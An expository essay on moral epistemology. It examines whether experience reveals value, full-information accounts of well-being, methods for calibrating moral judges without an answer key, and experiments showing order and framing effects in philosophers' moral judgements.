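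Paul's argument also allows the professor to know more than it may seem to. Someone who has never had a kidney stone can know that it is dreadful, because she can see what sufferers do to get rid of it. The professor can likewise learn from patients how often they are in pain and whether they are glad to be alive. She still doesn't know what paraplegia is like, but that alone doesn't show that she can't know how good or bad it is. Anton Tupa, whose dissertation Gwern surveys in the forum post *Against utilitarianism*, doubts that knowing what something is like is "evaluative in any important sense".

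### From feeling to value

Neil Sinhababu and Sharon Hewitt Rawlette disagree with Tupa. They think that a person who feels pleasure or agony can be directly aware of its goodness or badness. In "The Epistemic Argument for Hedonism", Sinhababu argues roughly as follows:

1. People can reliably tell what their own experiences feel like by attending to them.
2. Someone who attends to her pleasure finds that it is good, in much the way that someone who attends to an experience of lemon yellow finds that it is bright.
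3. So she has a reliable basis for believing that pleasure is good.
4. The other ways in which people form moral beliefs are unreliable, because they have produced enormous disagreement.
5. So the well-supported view is hedonism, on which pleasure is the only thing good in itself and displeasure the only thing bad in itself.

Rawlette relies less on disagreement in *The Feeling of Value* (2016). She holds that the value of some feelings is part of how they feel, so the badness of agony is part of what agony is like. In her view, people get their concepts of good and bad from such feelings, much as they get the concept of red from seeing red things. If either philosopher is right, experience gives a judge contact with value itself, not just more facts.

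Critics mostly attack the second premise. When a woman in a hot bath notices that it feels good, she may have noticed only that it is pleasant and that she wants it to continue. Being pleasant and being valuable could still be different properties, and a Stoic could enjoy the bath while denying that her enjoyment has any value. Rawlette can answer that the Stoic is using a theory to talk herself out of what she feels. This answer is convincing for severe pain, because it is hard to imagine someone in agony who finds it unpleasant but otherwise neutral. It is less convincing for mild pleasures, because people can easily be indifferent to them.

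Another reply uses pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which patients say that they feel pain but do not mind it. If they describe their experience correctly, the sensation of pain is not bad by itself. Defenders can answer that the bad part is the displeasure that usually accompanies the sensation, which these patients don't feel. This answer seems fair, but it makes the first premise harder to rely on, because ordinary people don't notice that their pain has two parts.

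The fourth premise may also undermine the argument, because philosophers disagree about whether attending to a pleasure shows that it is good. If disagreement discredits other moral beliefs, it seems to discredit this one too. Sinhababu could reply that everyone has the same experience and that the critics' theories lead them to misdescribe it. But a Kantian could say the same about people who don't share her intuitions about lying.

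Even if the argument succeeds, it covers less than Mill wanted. It would let the builder know that a particular hour of pain was bad and that an evening with his daughter was good. To compare forty years with paraplegia to forty years without it, he would also have to remember many such hours correctly and add them up. And if anything besides feeling matters to how well a life goes, he will not learn about it from his feelings.

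### Could one person know every life?

The builder has lived two ways, but a person choosing a career or a country has many possible lives ahead of her. Some philosophers have therefore proposed full-information accounts of a person's good, which imagine a judge with all the relevant experience. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, retraces their reasoning. The simplest theory is that whatever a person desires is good for her, but she may desire a drug without knowing its long-term effects. So the theory has to be about what she would desire if she were informed. But even to choose between two films, she needs to know how each would affect her, and only someone who had seen both would know that. To choose between lives, she would need to have experienced them.

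A person's fully informed self might want things that would not suit the actual person. A labourer's informed self, for example, might long to prove theorems that the labourer cannot follow. Peter Railton therefore asked what the informed self would want the actual person to want, given her circumstances. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls theories of this kind Ideal Advisor accounts. Part of their appeal, Loeb (1995) explains in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, is that if a person's good depends on her own motivations, it is clear why she should care about it.

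*Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman 1988) discusses Richard Brandt's proposal that a good thing is one a person would still desire after repeatedly and vividly going over the relevant information. The objection is that no human being can know everything. A person would have to change a great deal to do so, and different changes might leave her with different desires. In that case, there is no single answer to what she would want if she knew everything, and it is unclear which version of her to consult as an adviser.

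According to Norlin's (1995) review of her paper, Rosati also objects that a person may not care what her adviser wants. If she lacks empathy, for example, an empathetic adviser's concern for her friends may not move her. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers a related argument of Rosati's by counting a person's ideals among her motivations. A person would then have a reason of her own to listen to a kinder adviser if she wished she were kinder, but not otherwise.

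The other objection is that no such adviser could exist. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream is easy, because eating one doesn't change a person's tastes. But normal people have to be one sort of person to fully appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others, and another sort to fully appreciate a life of complete obtuseness. Rosati thinks an adviser who could appreciate both would be so changeable that she would have no character of her own from which to prefer one. Shemmer thinks a version of this argument, which he also attributes to Sobel, succeeds against the usual theory. Norlin objects that Rosati shows only that such a person is very hard to imagine, not that she is impossible.

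### One life after another

Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), considers how the adviser might get her experience. She could live the lives one after another and remember them all, but then she would bring memories of earlier lives to each later one. Someone who remembers eleven earlier marriages, for example, cannot experience love as if for the first time. If the memories change how a life feels, she has not experienced that life as an ordinary person would.

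The order of the lives also matters. Any given life comes first in only 24 of the 120 possible orders of five lives. In the rest, the adviser already remembers at least one other life. If she lives with paraplegia straight after a life of walking, she may feel it mainly as a loss. After a life of constant severe pain, she may feel it mainly as a relief. Hume noticed the same effect in art, where inferior work becomes painful to someone who knows the best. This effect may help a critic grade paintings, but it distorts a judgment of how much a villager enjoys the only painting he has ever seen.

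The order in which the adviser experiences the five lives does no harm if it changes only how strongly she feels and she ranks the lives the same way in all 120 possible orders. If the rankings differ, averaging them would not help much. The average would show how good a life seems to someone who has first lived a random selection of the others, and no real person is in that position.

Amnesia would remove this problem. The adviser forgets everything before each life, so that every life is her first, and recovers all the memories at the end. But she still has to judge the lives from some point of view. She may remember that other people's feelings seemed unimportant when she was obtuse, and that nothing seemed to matter more when she was sympathetic. Her judgment of each life depends on which of these views she takes, and she needs a reason to choose between them. Sobel also suggests that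 such an adviser might go mad, or find our limited lives so pathetic that she wished us dead. Gwern dismisses this as attributing human weaknesses to an idealised judge.

### Easier comparisons

A defender can make the adviser's task easier by asking her only how satisfying each life felt, rather than which one she wants. Her own ideals then matter much less. Someone who has lived as both a sadist and a philanthropist might report that the sadist's life was more enjoyable and still be horrified by it. Different advisers could well agree on such reports. But people who ask which life is better usually want to know more than which felt better, so this defence changes the question.

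She could also compare the lives two at a time. Five lives make only ten pairs, or twenty trials if she takes each pair in both orders. She would need to forget each trial before the next. Some pairs will be too close to call, so she might be unable to separate A from B or B from C and yet be sure that A is better than C. If a win counts for two points and a tie for one, A scores three, B two and C one, which is a sensible ranking even though she couldn't see every difference.

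Such a ranking may contain mistakes. Gwern argues that this is acceptable, and that Sobel's objections depend on demanding a judge who never errs. One commenter on Gwern's post imagines Alice, who spends a day reading a good book, and Bob, who spends it being beaten by angry baboons. Anyone can tell whose day was better. Another commenter replies that a person can solve one easy case without having a method for all of them. This is a fair objection to a theory that defines every person's good by an adviser's verdict, but someone who only wants evidence about a particular choice does not need a method for every case.

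Norlin suggests requiring an adviser to know only what the person she advises is capable of knowing. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, also thinks a more modest information condition might avoid the objections. Sobel argued that the limits full-information theories remove help to shape our ability to value anything. An adviser who meets only the modest condition keeps many of those limits, but she may be wrong about lives that neither she nor anyone she consults has lived.

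For everything else she has imagination and testimony. The professor cannot live with paraplegia and then forget it, but she can ask the builder what surprised him and which of her guesses were wrong. She should remember that he could walk before he was paralysed. She could also talk to people who remember months of paralysis but can walk again, as many can after Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. If they and the builder describe the same losses, the order probably doesn't explain those losses. If their accounts differ, she can ask the builder about the differences before the committee votes.

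## Checking a moral judge when no answer key exists

A technician can check a thermometer by putting it in melting ice, which is known to be at 0°C. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, anyone can count how many of those days were wet. Both are examples of calibration, which means checking an instrument or a judge against something known to learn how far to trust them elsewhere.

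Suppose the professor tells the hospital's manager that patients with spinal injuries should have lower priority for intensive-care beds, and the builder tells him they should not. The manager has no settled view and must decide whom to rely on. He would like to know how often each has been right about such questions, but nobody has a list of the right answers.

### Cummins and the telescope

Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, raised this problem for philosophical intuitions, the judgements about particular cases that philosophers use to test their theories. He argued that reflective equilibrium is ordinary scientific method with intuitions in place of observations. But scientists can check the sources of their observations. Galileo's opponents suspected that his telescope had produced the mountains he saw on the moon. The proper answer was to point it at things of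 known size, shape and colour and see how it distorted them.

Irikefe, in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, sets out four conditions that Cummins places on an answer key for intuitions:

- It must give access to the facts that the intuitions are about.
- It must not come from the intuitions under test.
- It must not come from any other source that needs calibrating, such as the intuitions of experts.
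- It must not rely on cases that everyone already agrees on, because there is no point in giving a test that nobody can fail.

Cummins thought that only a fully worked-out theory could supply an answer key for checking intuitions. But philosophers who had that theory could get all the answers from it and would no longer need intuitions. He therefore called intuition "epistemologically useless, since it can be calibrated only when it is not needed".

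Irikefe replies that eyesight would fail the same conditions. An eye doctor tests a patient with a chart of letters, but she uses her own eyes to mark the answers. If a colleague has tested her eyes, his eyes need testing too. The telescope has this problem too, since somebody had to look at the objects of known size. People do calibrate eyesight, so the third condition must be too strict.

This is a good reply to the third condition, but eyesight still has an advantage. Brian Weatherson has pointed out that people can use one sense to check another, and that it is hard to see how to divide intuitions so that some could check the others. Irikefe answers that the second sense needs calibrating as well. That is true, but sight and touch can still correct each other because they go wrong for different reasons. For example, a straight stick in water looks bent but feels straight. A moral judge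 has no obvious second source of this kind.

### Settled cases

In 2012, Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues proposed a less demanding check, which they call extrapolative calibration. It requires some cases with known answers and a theory of the instrument that explains why success on those cases should carry over to others. Galileo faced a similar problem with the telescope. According to Edouard Machery, whom Irikefe quotes, people tested it on towers and other objects on earth, not on the moon's mountains. Opponents such as Martin Horky could therefore argue that it might behave differently when pointed at the sky.

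According to Harvard Medical School's *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics*, clinical ethicists agree that a patient with the capacity to decide may make bad decisions or refuse all treatment, and that a relative who decides for a patient should speak for the patient. The manager could test candidates on points like these and fail anyone who thinks doctors may overrule any foolish refusal. But nearly every serious candidate would pass, and a failure might show only that the candidate had not read the hospital's policies. The test would exclude a few bad judges but would not help him choose between the professor and the builder.

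He would also need a reason to think that someone who is right about the easy cases will be right about the intensive-care rule. Weinberg and colleagues thought philosophers had no such reason. In their view, nobody has a theory connecting easy, everyday intuitions to the cases philosophers argue about. For the intuitions of experts, or those that people reach after reflection, there is a theory but no secure set of known answers.

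Irikefe believes the missing theory already exists. On this theory, people judge philosophical cases with the same abilities they use in daily life. Jennifer Nagel, for example, compares seeing that a character in a thought experiment lacks knowledge to recognising a friend's face. Irikefe adds that philosophers should use cases that could easily happen in the world as it is now, which excludes two people merging into one. Winning the lottery qualifies, although it is very unlikely, because only a few balls would have to fall differently.

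He also cites a 2015 study in which Guy Kahane and colleagues asked people about dilemmas such as whether to push a stranger off a footbridge to save several others. People who accepted the sacrifice also tended to be more lenient about ordinary business misconduct, such as an executive padding his expenses by $3,000 (r = .25). The link was slightly stronger for those who rated the sacrifice as less wrong (r = .31), but even then the two sets of answers shared only about a tenth of their variation. Irikefe uses the result to show that judgements about imaginary cases are connected to everyday morality. It does show that, but both sets of judgements could still be wrong in the same way.

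The intensive-care rule is realistic enough to meet Irikefe's condition, but it may require a different ability than easy cases test. Most people can see that it is cruel to mock a patient. Deciding whose claim to a bed is stronger when both patients may die is much harder, and someone excellent at the first could be poor at the second. A slaveholder might have correctly judged every case of kindness and cruelty among his white neighbours and still been wrong about slavery. The answer key can also be wrong, since his list of settled cases might have included the duty to return a runaway slave.

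Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, argues that moral expertise consists at least partly in knowing the correct or best moral theory. If so, an examiner would have to know which theory was correct to confirm that someone was an expert, and would be back in the position Cummins described. The Harvard Medical School ethicists think their competence does not depend on this debate. That is plausible for the points they all accept, but less so for a rule on which their theories would give different advice.

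### Recognising an expert without being one

Sarah McGrath applied the problem to people who want moral advice. In her 2008 paper "Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise", she accepts that some people may be much better than others at answering moral questions, but argues that we cannot tell who they are because we have no "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy". She adds that moral philosophers still disagree after long study. Sherman (2014) discusses her paper at length in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*.

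In the podcast episode *Sarah McGrath*, McGrath told the bioethics podcast's hosts, Pierson and Gibert, that people can check whether a weather app is reliable by going outside, and can identify a good cobbler by his shoes without knowing how to make them. But anyone who wants to know whether Peter Singer, a utilitarian, is more reliable than Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, has to use their own moral judgement.

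This may explain why taking moral advice on trust can seem odd. In McGrath's example, a man sees nothing wrong with eating meat but gives it up because his wife says it is immoral. Nobody would be surprised if he turned left because his wife, who has a better sense of direction, told him to. McGrath thinks this difference is compatible with the existence of objective moral facts. The husband has seen who gets lost, but he may have no comparable evidence about who is right on moral questions.

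People who most need moral advice are likely to choose the worst advisers. As the podcast's hosts point out, a person with a terrible sense of direction can still identify someone with a good one. But a person with unreliable moral views will tend to trust those who agree with him, who will share his mistakes. In 2007, Michael Cholbi called a similar difficulty the credentials problem. Moral experts do not need other people's expertise, and non-experts do not know enough to tell whether advice about a complex case is correct. He concluded that the problem of identifying moral experts is insurmountable.

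Cholbi's argument works best if people are either experts or unable to judge at all, but most are somewhere in between. Someone who cannot solve a crossword clue may still see that an answer is right once he hears it. In the same way, the manager might not notice that the professor's rule counts a disability against patients twice, but he might recognise the mistake when the builder explains it. Moral arguments rarely settle a question as completely as crossing letters settle a clue, so this helps the manager but doesn't guarantee that he will judge correctly. McGrath's view is milder than Cholbi's. She thinks ethics differs from other subjects in degree, and suggests, for instance, that social unrest is some evidence of injustice.

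Sherman points out that if nobody had any reason to trust one person's moral judgement over another's, and he gave everyone's opinion equal weight, he would have to side with large majorities. He tentatively thinks nothing is inherently wrong with human cloning, but most Americans in a 2014 Gallup poll thought it was wrong, so he would have to become confident that they were right. Sherman therefore rejects the assumption that people who cannot identify experts have no reason to trust anyone more than anyone else. They may still have grounds for thinking one side is more likely to be mistaken.

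### Goldman's evidence for novices

Alvin Goldman asked where such grounds could come from in his 2001 article "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?". His novice has to choose between two experts who disagree about something she cannot assess herself. He lists five kinds of evidence that she could use:

- the arguments that each expert gives, and how well each answers the other;
- the opinions of other experts;
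- assessments of the experts by people qualified to judge them, including degrees and other credentials;
- signs that an expert has an interest or bias;
- the experts' track records.

The professor's quick answers to every objection may mislead the manager, because she would answer just as quickly if she were wrong. Other experts' agreement with her is weak evidence if they took their opinion from her. Her degrees show that she knows the subject, but McGrath doubts that knowledge of this kind makes anyone reliable. Singer has proposed that moral experts reason well, understand moral concepts, know the main theories and the relevant facts, and have time to think. McGrath objects that undergraduates who paid attention in an introductory course would meet these criteria.

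Ordinary people do not seem to put much weight on credentials in ethics. Schmittat and Burgmer, in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, asked 47 people what a moral expert is. The most common kind of answer was someone who knows right from wrong, and only four of the 54 points they made concerned education. In a later study, participants thought virtue mattered more than formal qualifications for moral experts, but less for medical experts. Some participants had suggested professional judges as moral experts, but the judges the researchers surveyed neither claimed to have the traits participants had suggested nor strongly believed in moral expertise. Cholbi would have some sympathy with the preference for virtue, since he finds it odd to call someone a moral expert if she is indifferent to her own advice. But a novice who looks for virtue has to know which traits are virtues, which is also a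 moral question.

Looking for bias is a more useful way to check a moral judge. King (2011), in *McGrath on Moral Knowledge*, argued that McGrath had not given enough support for the key premise of her sceptical argument and that there was good reason to think it false. Sherman reports that in her reply that year, McGrath accepted one of his examples, in which abolitionists had good reason to think they were better placed to judge than their opponents, because money from the slave trade could distort their opponents' judgement. The abolitionists had no independent check to show that money distorts moral views in particular. But people can check that it distorts judgement in other areas, and it would be strange if ethics were the exception.

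McGrath then asked whether there is any current controversy in which one side clearly depends on bad arguments, false information or obvious bias. The challenge is fair because in many disputes both sides have something to gain. For example, the builder might need a bed himself, and the professor's reputation depends on her theory.

Goldman points out that a novice can sometimes check an expert's track record, because she can verify a prediction later even if she could not assess it when it was made. She may have no idea how an astronomer predicts an eclipse, but she can look at the sky on the day. The manager can check the factual parts of the professor's advice in this way, but not the moral part. If the professor predicts that patients will regret having had intensive care, the manager can ask those who survive.

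McGrath suggests using a personal track record instead. Suppose the manager has disagreed with a colleague about twenty moral questions and has since come to agree with her about fifteen of them. It then seems reasonable for him to think she is more likely to be right about the next one. This is evidence, but its strength depends on why he changed his mind. If she was more forceful or he wanted her approval, the fifteen changes show only her influence. They count for more if he changed his mind because of things that happened to him when she was not around.

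Pierson and Gibert wondered whether the same approach could identify whole schools of thought. Jeremy Bentham was ahead of his time on animals and Mill on women, and both were utilitarians. McGrath agreed that this counts in favour of utilitarianism, but said we would also have to compare the records of Kantians and others. A fair record would include failures too, such as Mill's defence of despotic government for peoples he called barbarians, which few of his admirers mention when they list his successes. Even with a complete list, the people marking it would be using their own moral views, so they would learn who was early to believe what they now believe.

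### Measuring moral goodness

An instrument that measured virtue would help people find virtuous advisers. Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness*, call such an instrument a "moralometer" and ask what it would take to build one. Their subject is how good a person is, not how well she judges moral questions, and a kind and honest person may still give poor advice about hospital policy. But both are hard to measure without an answer key.

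According to their analysis, a moralometer needs four things. There must be general facts about how good people are. The measure must correctly identify traits and actions as good or bad, give each the right weight, and apply clearly and consistently to different people, groups and times.

The simplest measure is to have people rate how moral someone is from 0 to 100, deciding for themselves what "moral" means. Sun and Schwitzgebel call this measure flexible. In their example, Abigail is more compassionate and fair than Chien-Ho but less pure and less respectful of authority. A judge who cares only about compassion and fairness prefers Abigail, while one who counts all four traits prefers Chien-Ho. The ratings therefore reflect the judges' standards as much as the two people. They may also be badly wrong. Adolf Eichmann, for example, apparently thought highly of his fellow Nazis' moral character.

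A fixed measure avoids some of this because the researchers choose the criteria in advance. They might choose traits that most people consider moral. Undergraduates at two American universities agreed almost perfectly about which traits these are (r = .98), with compassion, honesty and fairness near the top. But agreement among students in one country is weak evidence that they are right, and Sun and Schwitzgebel note that most people once accepted slavery. Researchers could use an ethical theory instead, but they would have to defend it. For example, a utilitarian measure would score a person higher for giving $20,000 to the global poor than for spending it on her child's tuition. Many people would not recognise that as a measure of goodness.

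They think some moral comparisons can be made. Stalin, whatever his virtues, was clearly worse than Martin Luther King. But they doubt anyone can say precisely how much generosity makes up for playing favourites. They think researchers have a better chance of measuring narrower traits such as honesty or compassion, though serious problems remain. Such measures would help the manager check whether the professor reports figures honestly, but not whether her rule is right.

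### Test questions with known answers

People who work with experts in other fields have developed more modest ways to check them. The three techniques below were not designed to find moral truths, and the moral examples apply them in ways their inventors did not.

Roger Cooke's method, which risk analysts use, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The analyst knows the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the experts do not. For every quantity, each expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, which she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If she is well calibrated, then on twenty questions about one true value should fall below her low figure, nine between the low and middle figures, nine between the middle and high figures, and one above the high figure.

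Suppose one expert gets exactly this result, while another gets five answers in each group. The second expert was far too confident, because half the answers fell outside ranges that should have contained nine-tenths of them. Cooke's calibration score is roughly the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. It is 1 for the first expert and about 0.0001 for the second. The method multiplies this score by another that is higher for narrower ranges, so experts can't earn a high weight just by giving wide ranges. An expert whose calibration score falls below a set cut-off gets no weight.

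The manager could use this almost unchanged to test the professor and the builder on the facts behind the intensive-care rule. He could ask them what percentage of patients survive a year after a spinal injury, and what percentage of the survivors are glad to be alive. The professor, who expects patients to be much gloomier than they are, would do badly on the second kind of question. That would be a good reason to give less weight to any conclusion that depended on this expectation.

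To use the method on moral questions, a tester would have to ask each judge for verdicts and how confident she is in each. About 80% of the verdicts she gives with 80% confidence should match the answer key. But hard cases have no key, and on easy cases every good judge will be certain and correct, so they will all get the same weight. The tester might try questions that were once controversial, such as whether doctors should tell patients that they have cancer, but anyone who trained recently has already learned the accepted answer, so the test would measure what she was taught more than how well she judges.

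### Consistency without answers

The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. David Weiss and James Shanteau developed it from an idea of the statistician William Cochran. They reasoned that an expert should distinguish between different cases and judge the same case the same way each time. The ratio divides the first quality, which they call discrimination, by inconsistency.

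Suppose the professor and the builder rate, from 0 to 10, how strong a claim each of four patients has to a bed. Six weeks later, they rate the same patients again, with the names changed and the files reordered to make their first answers harder to remember.

| Patient | Professor, first time | Professor, second time | Builder, first time | Builder, second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
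| B | 6 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The manager calculates the professor's discrimination by averaging her two ratings for each patient, taking the variance of these four averages and multiplying it by two, because each patient has two ratings. This gives 19.3. He calculates her inconsistency by taking the variance between the two ratings of each patient and averaging it over the four patients, which gives 0.5. Her ratio is therefore about 39. The builder's discrimination is 8.5 and his inconsistency is 3.5, so his ratio is about 2.4.

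The builder's low score counts against him, because if he gives patient A a 7 and then a 3 on the same facts, at least one of those ratings must be wrong. With yes-or-no verdicts, the manager can calculate the minimum number of mistakes. If a judge decides 100 cases twice and reverses herself on 30, at least 30 of her 200 verdicts were wrong, whatever the right answers are.

The professor's high score is less informative. A judge who rated patients by height would distinguish sharply between them and give each the same rating every time, so her ratio would be higher than the professor's. Weiss and Shanteau accept that someone can consistently follow a wrong rule, and they consider a high ratio necessary but not sufficient for expertise.

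In ethics, a high ratio may not even be necessary. Suppose a third judge thinks that all four patients have an equal claim and should draw lots. She gives everyone a 5 both times, so her discrimination and inconsistency are both zero and her ratio is undefined. If she wavers between 5 and 6, her ratio will be very low. Her view may be correct, but she would score badly for holding it. The manager would do better to look at inconsistency alone.

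### Competence from agreement alone

Cultural consensus theory estimates how much each person knows from how often that person agrees with the others. A. Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder published it in 1986 for anthropologists, who often ask questions about a culture without knowing the answers. An anthropologist might ask villagers which illnesses they consider contagious. People who know the answers will tend to agree with one another, while people who guess will agree only by chance.

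In the version for yes-or-no questions, each person has a competence D, the probability that she knows the answer. When she does not know, she guesses and is right half the time. A person with a competence of 0.8 therefore gets 90% of the answers right, 80% from knowledge and 10% from lucky guesses.

Suppose three members of the committee, Ann, Ben and Cara, answer the same set of moral questions separately. The probability that Ann and Ben both know an answer is D(Ann) × D(Ben), and when they both know it, they must agree. Otherwise, at least one of them is guessing, so they agree half the time. The chance that they agree is therefore (1 + D(Ann) × D(Ben)) / 2.

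Ann and Ben agree on 74% of the questions, Ann and Cara on 70%, and Ben and Cara on 65%. The manager can now work backwards:

1. He doubles each figure and subtracts one. This gives 0.48 for Ann's competence times Ben's, 0.40 for Ann's times Cara's, and 0.30 for Ben's times Cara's.
2. He multiplies the first two products and divides by the third. Ben's and Cara's competences cancel out, leaving Ann's competence squared: 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64.
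3. Ann's competence is therefore 0.8. Dividing 0.48 and 0.40 by 0.8 gives 0.6 for Ben and 0.5 for Cara.

On these estimates, Ann is right 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Cara 75%. The manager can also estimate the answers. If he started with no view and all three say yes, the odds are 108 to 1 in favour of yes. If Ann says yes and the others say no, the odds are 4 to 3 in favour of no.

Ann, Ben and Cara could get these impressive results even if they were all wrong, because the calculation never uses the right answers. It assumes that when two people agree more often than chance, they do so because both know the truth. Suppose instead that all three grew up with the same prejudice against disabled people, and that the answers they think they know are the ones the prejudice implies. They would still agree on 74%, 70% and 65% of the questions, and the manager would calculate the same competences.

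If the prejudice gave the right answer to 70% of the questions, Ann would on average be right 66% of the time, Ben 62% and Cara 60%. If it gave the wrong answer to all of them, they would be right 10%, 20% and 25% of the time. The algebra allows this because 0.64 has a negative square root as well as a positive one, so competences of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.5 fit the data equally well. The manager chose the positive figures because he assumed that his colleagues were not systematically wrong.

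This assumption is usually harmless for the anthropologist, because she wants to know what the villagers believe. If they are all wrong about an illness in the same way, their shared belief is still the correct answer to her question. The manager, however, wants to know which rule is right.

More judges would help him notice some problems. With three judges, he has three agreement figures and three unknown competences, so he has no spare figures to test the model. A fourth judge gives him six figures and four unknowns. If the committee contains two camps with different moral outlooks, there may be no set of competences that fits all six figures, and he will then know something is wrong.

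But suppose the fourth judge, Dan, agrees with Ann 34% of the time, with Ben 38% and with Cara 40%. This fits the model perfectly and gives him a competence of −0.4, so he seems to be right only 30% of the time. Yet if the other three share a prejudice that is always wrong, as slaveholders on a committee with an abolitionist would have, Dan is right 70% of the time. A manager who removed him for his low score would then lose the committee's best judge.

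The manager could apply all three techniques to a panel of doctors who favour the professor's rule. Retesting them would show which doctors change their verdicts on the same file, and the consensus analysis would show which disagree with the rest. Cooke's test questions could reveal a factual mistake they all share, such as the belief that few people with spinal injuries are glad to be alive. But if the doctors know how patients feel and still believe that a disabled person's life matters less, they could score very highly on all three.

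## How trained ethicists have done in experiments

The professor's claim to a seat on the committee rests mainly on her training. Whether such training improves moral judgement is partly an empirical question, which researchers have tried to answer by giving philosophers and non-philosophers the same moral problems.

Singer argued in his 1972 article "Moral Experts" that, given philosophers' reasoning skills, grasp of moral concepts and time to think, it would be surprising if they were not generally better than other people at reaching sound moral conclusions. He was replying to C. D. Broad and A. J. Ayer, who had denied that moral philosophers have any business telling people what to do.

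Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, disagrees that time is part of being an expert, though he thinks it helps people become one. An expert cook works faster than a beginner, and if two people reach the same conclusion from the same starting points, the slower one is not the greater expert.

David Archard argued against Singer's conclusion in 2011. As Mintz-Woo reports his objection, moral philosophy draws heavily on common-sense morality, so philosophers should not claim to see moral truths that the public cannot. But philosophers could start from common sense and still be better at working out what follows from it, just as an accountant can find mistakes that the shopkeeper missed in receipts anyone can read. This reply does not help if philosophers' reactions to particular cases are as unreliable as everyone else's, because they would be reasoning from those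 reactions. Most of the experiments test these reactions.

### Changing the order of the cases

Without an answer key, experimenters usually change something that should make no difference and see whether the verdicts change too.

The best-known experiments use the trolley problem. In the Switch case, someone diverts a runaway boxcar from five people onto a sidetrack, where it kills one. In the Push case, someone saves the five by pushing a man into the boxcar's path. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave people both cases in different orders. According to *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a review of such experiments, the participants were 324 philosophers, 753 other academics and 1,389 non-academics. The table shows how many people in each group rated the two actions as equally good or bad.

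| Group | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics | 50% | 75% |
| Other academics | 55% | 71% |
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |

People's opinion of pushing is fairly steady, but when they have just judged pushing, they tend to judge flipping the switch the same way. Philosophers showed this pattern as much as other people did. The results were similar for moral luck (a drunk driver hits a tree, or hits a girl) and for acts and omissions (snatching a drowning man's life vest, or not offering him yours).

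The order also seemed to affect which principles philosophers endorsed. Later in the questionnaire, they judged the doctrine of double effect, which implies that using someone's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing it as a side effect. Of those who saw Switch first, 62% endorsed it, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. Some had apparently adopted the principle that fit the verdicts they had just given.

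Critics wondered whether the philosophers had answered carelessly or had never formed a view about these cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman therefore recruited 497 new philosophers and 921 other academics for *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015). They asked participants how familiar they were with the problems and how settled their opinions were. They told half the participants to think about arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made that half wait at least 15 seconds before answering. Instead of Push, some participants saw a Drop case, in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim.

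The order effect appeared again. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), the average rating for Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. The ratings for Push differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. Across all participants, 24% gave Push and Switch the same rating when Switch came first, compared with 45% when it came second. So at least 21% of participants would have compared the two cases differently if they had seen them in the other order.

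Philosophers did no better than other academics, although one analysis found weak evidence of a slightly smaller order effect for them (p = .08). Professors who specialised in ethics seemed to do worse than other philosophers. Changing the order raised the share who rated the two cases alike from 26% to 56% among the specialists and from 42% to 52% among the rest. With only 99 specialists and many comparisons, this gap could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't support Singer's prediction.

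The instruction to reflect roughly doubled the time people spent on the first case, from 49 to 98 seconds. It also made them more likely to distinguish between the two cases, but it didn't make them less sensitive to their order.

A 2012 finding that the order of the cases changed how many philosophers endorsed double effect failed to replicate (59% endorsed it after one order and 62% after the other). The evidence that order affects verdicts is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it affects principles. The choice of cases did affect how many philosophers endorsed another principle. After the Drop case, 32% said it was morally better to harm someone face to face than less directly, compared with 22% after the Push case.

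Learning from one case to the next explains order effects better in beginners than in philosophers. Some critics say that changing one's mind between cases can be reasonable. A person who first reads about pushing a man in front of a trolley may notice that the man on the sidetrack also dies to save others, and so judge flipping the switch more harshly. But 77% of the philosophers already knew both the trolley problem and double effect, so they had little to learn from a short questionnaire. It is also odd that they didn't repeat the opinions they already held. The 40% who said their opinions were stable showed no smaller order effects than the others, so feeling sure of a long-held view is not good evidence that it is stable.

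### Changing the wording

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also used a problem made famous by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease is expected to kill 800 people. One programme will save 200 for certain, while the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everybody and otherwise saves nobody. When they described the outcomes in terms of how many people would "be saved", 32% of philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 79% when they described the same outcomes in terms of how many would "die". The figures for other academics were 43% and 83%.

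On these figures, the wording determined the answer for at least 47% of philosophers, a far larger effect than that of order. The effect of wording was slightly, but not significantly, larger for philosophers than for other academics. Philosophers who considered themselves experts on framing effects were affected too.

David Mandel has suggested that these answers may be rational. People could read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which makes the safe programme look better, and "600 people will die" as "at least 600", which makes it look worse. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that, if so, the wording should have had the same effect on the second problem people saw. Instead, answers to the second problem moved towards those people had given to the first. Experts would also have known that the numbers were meant to be exact.

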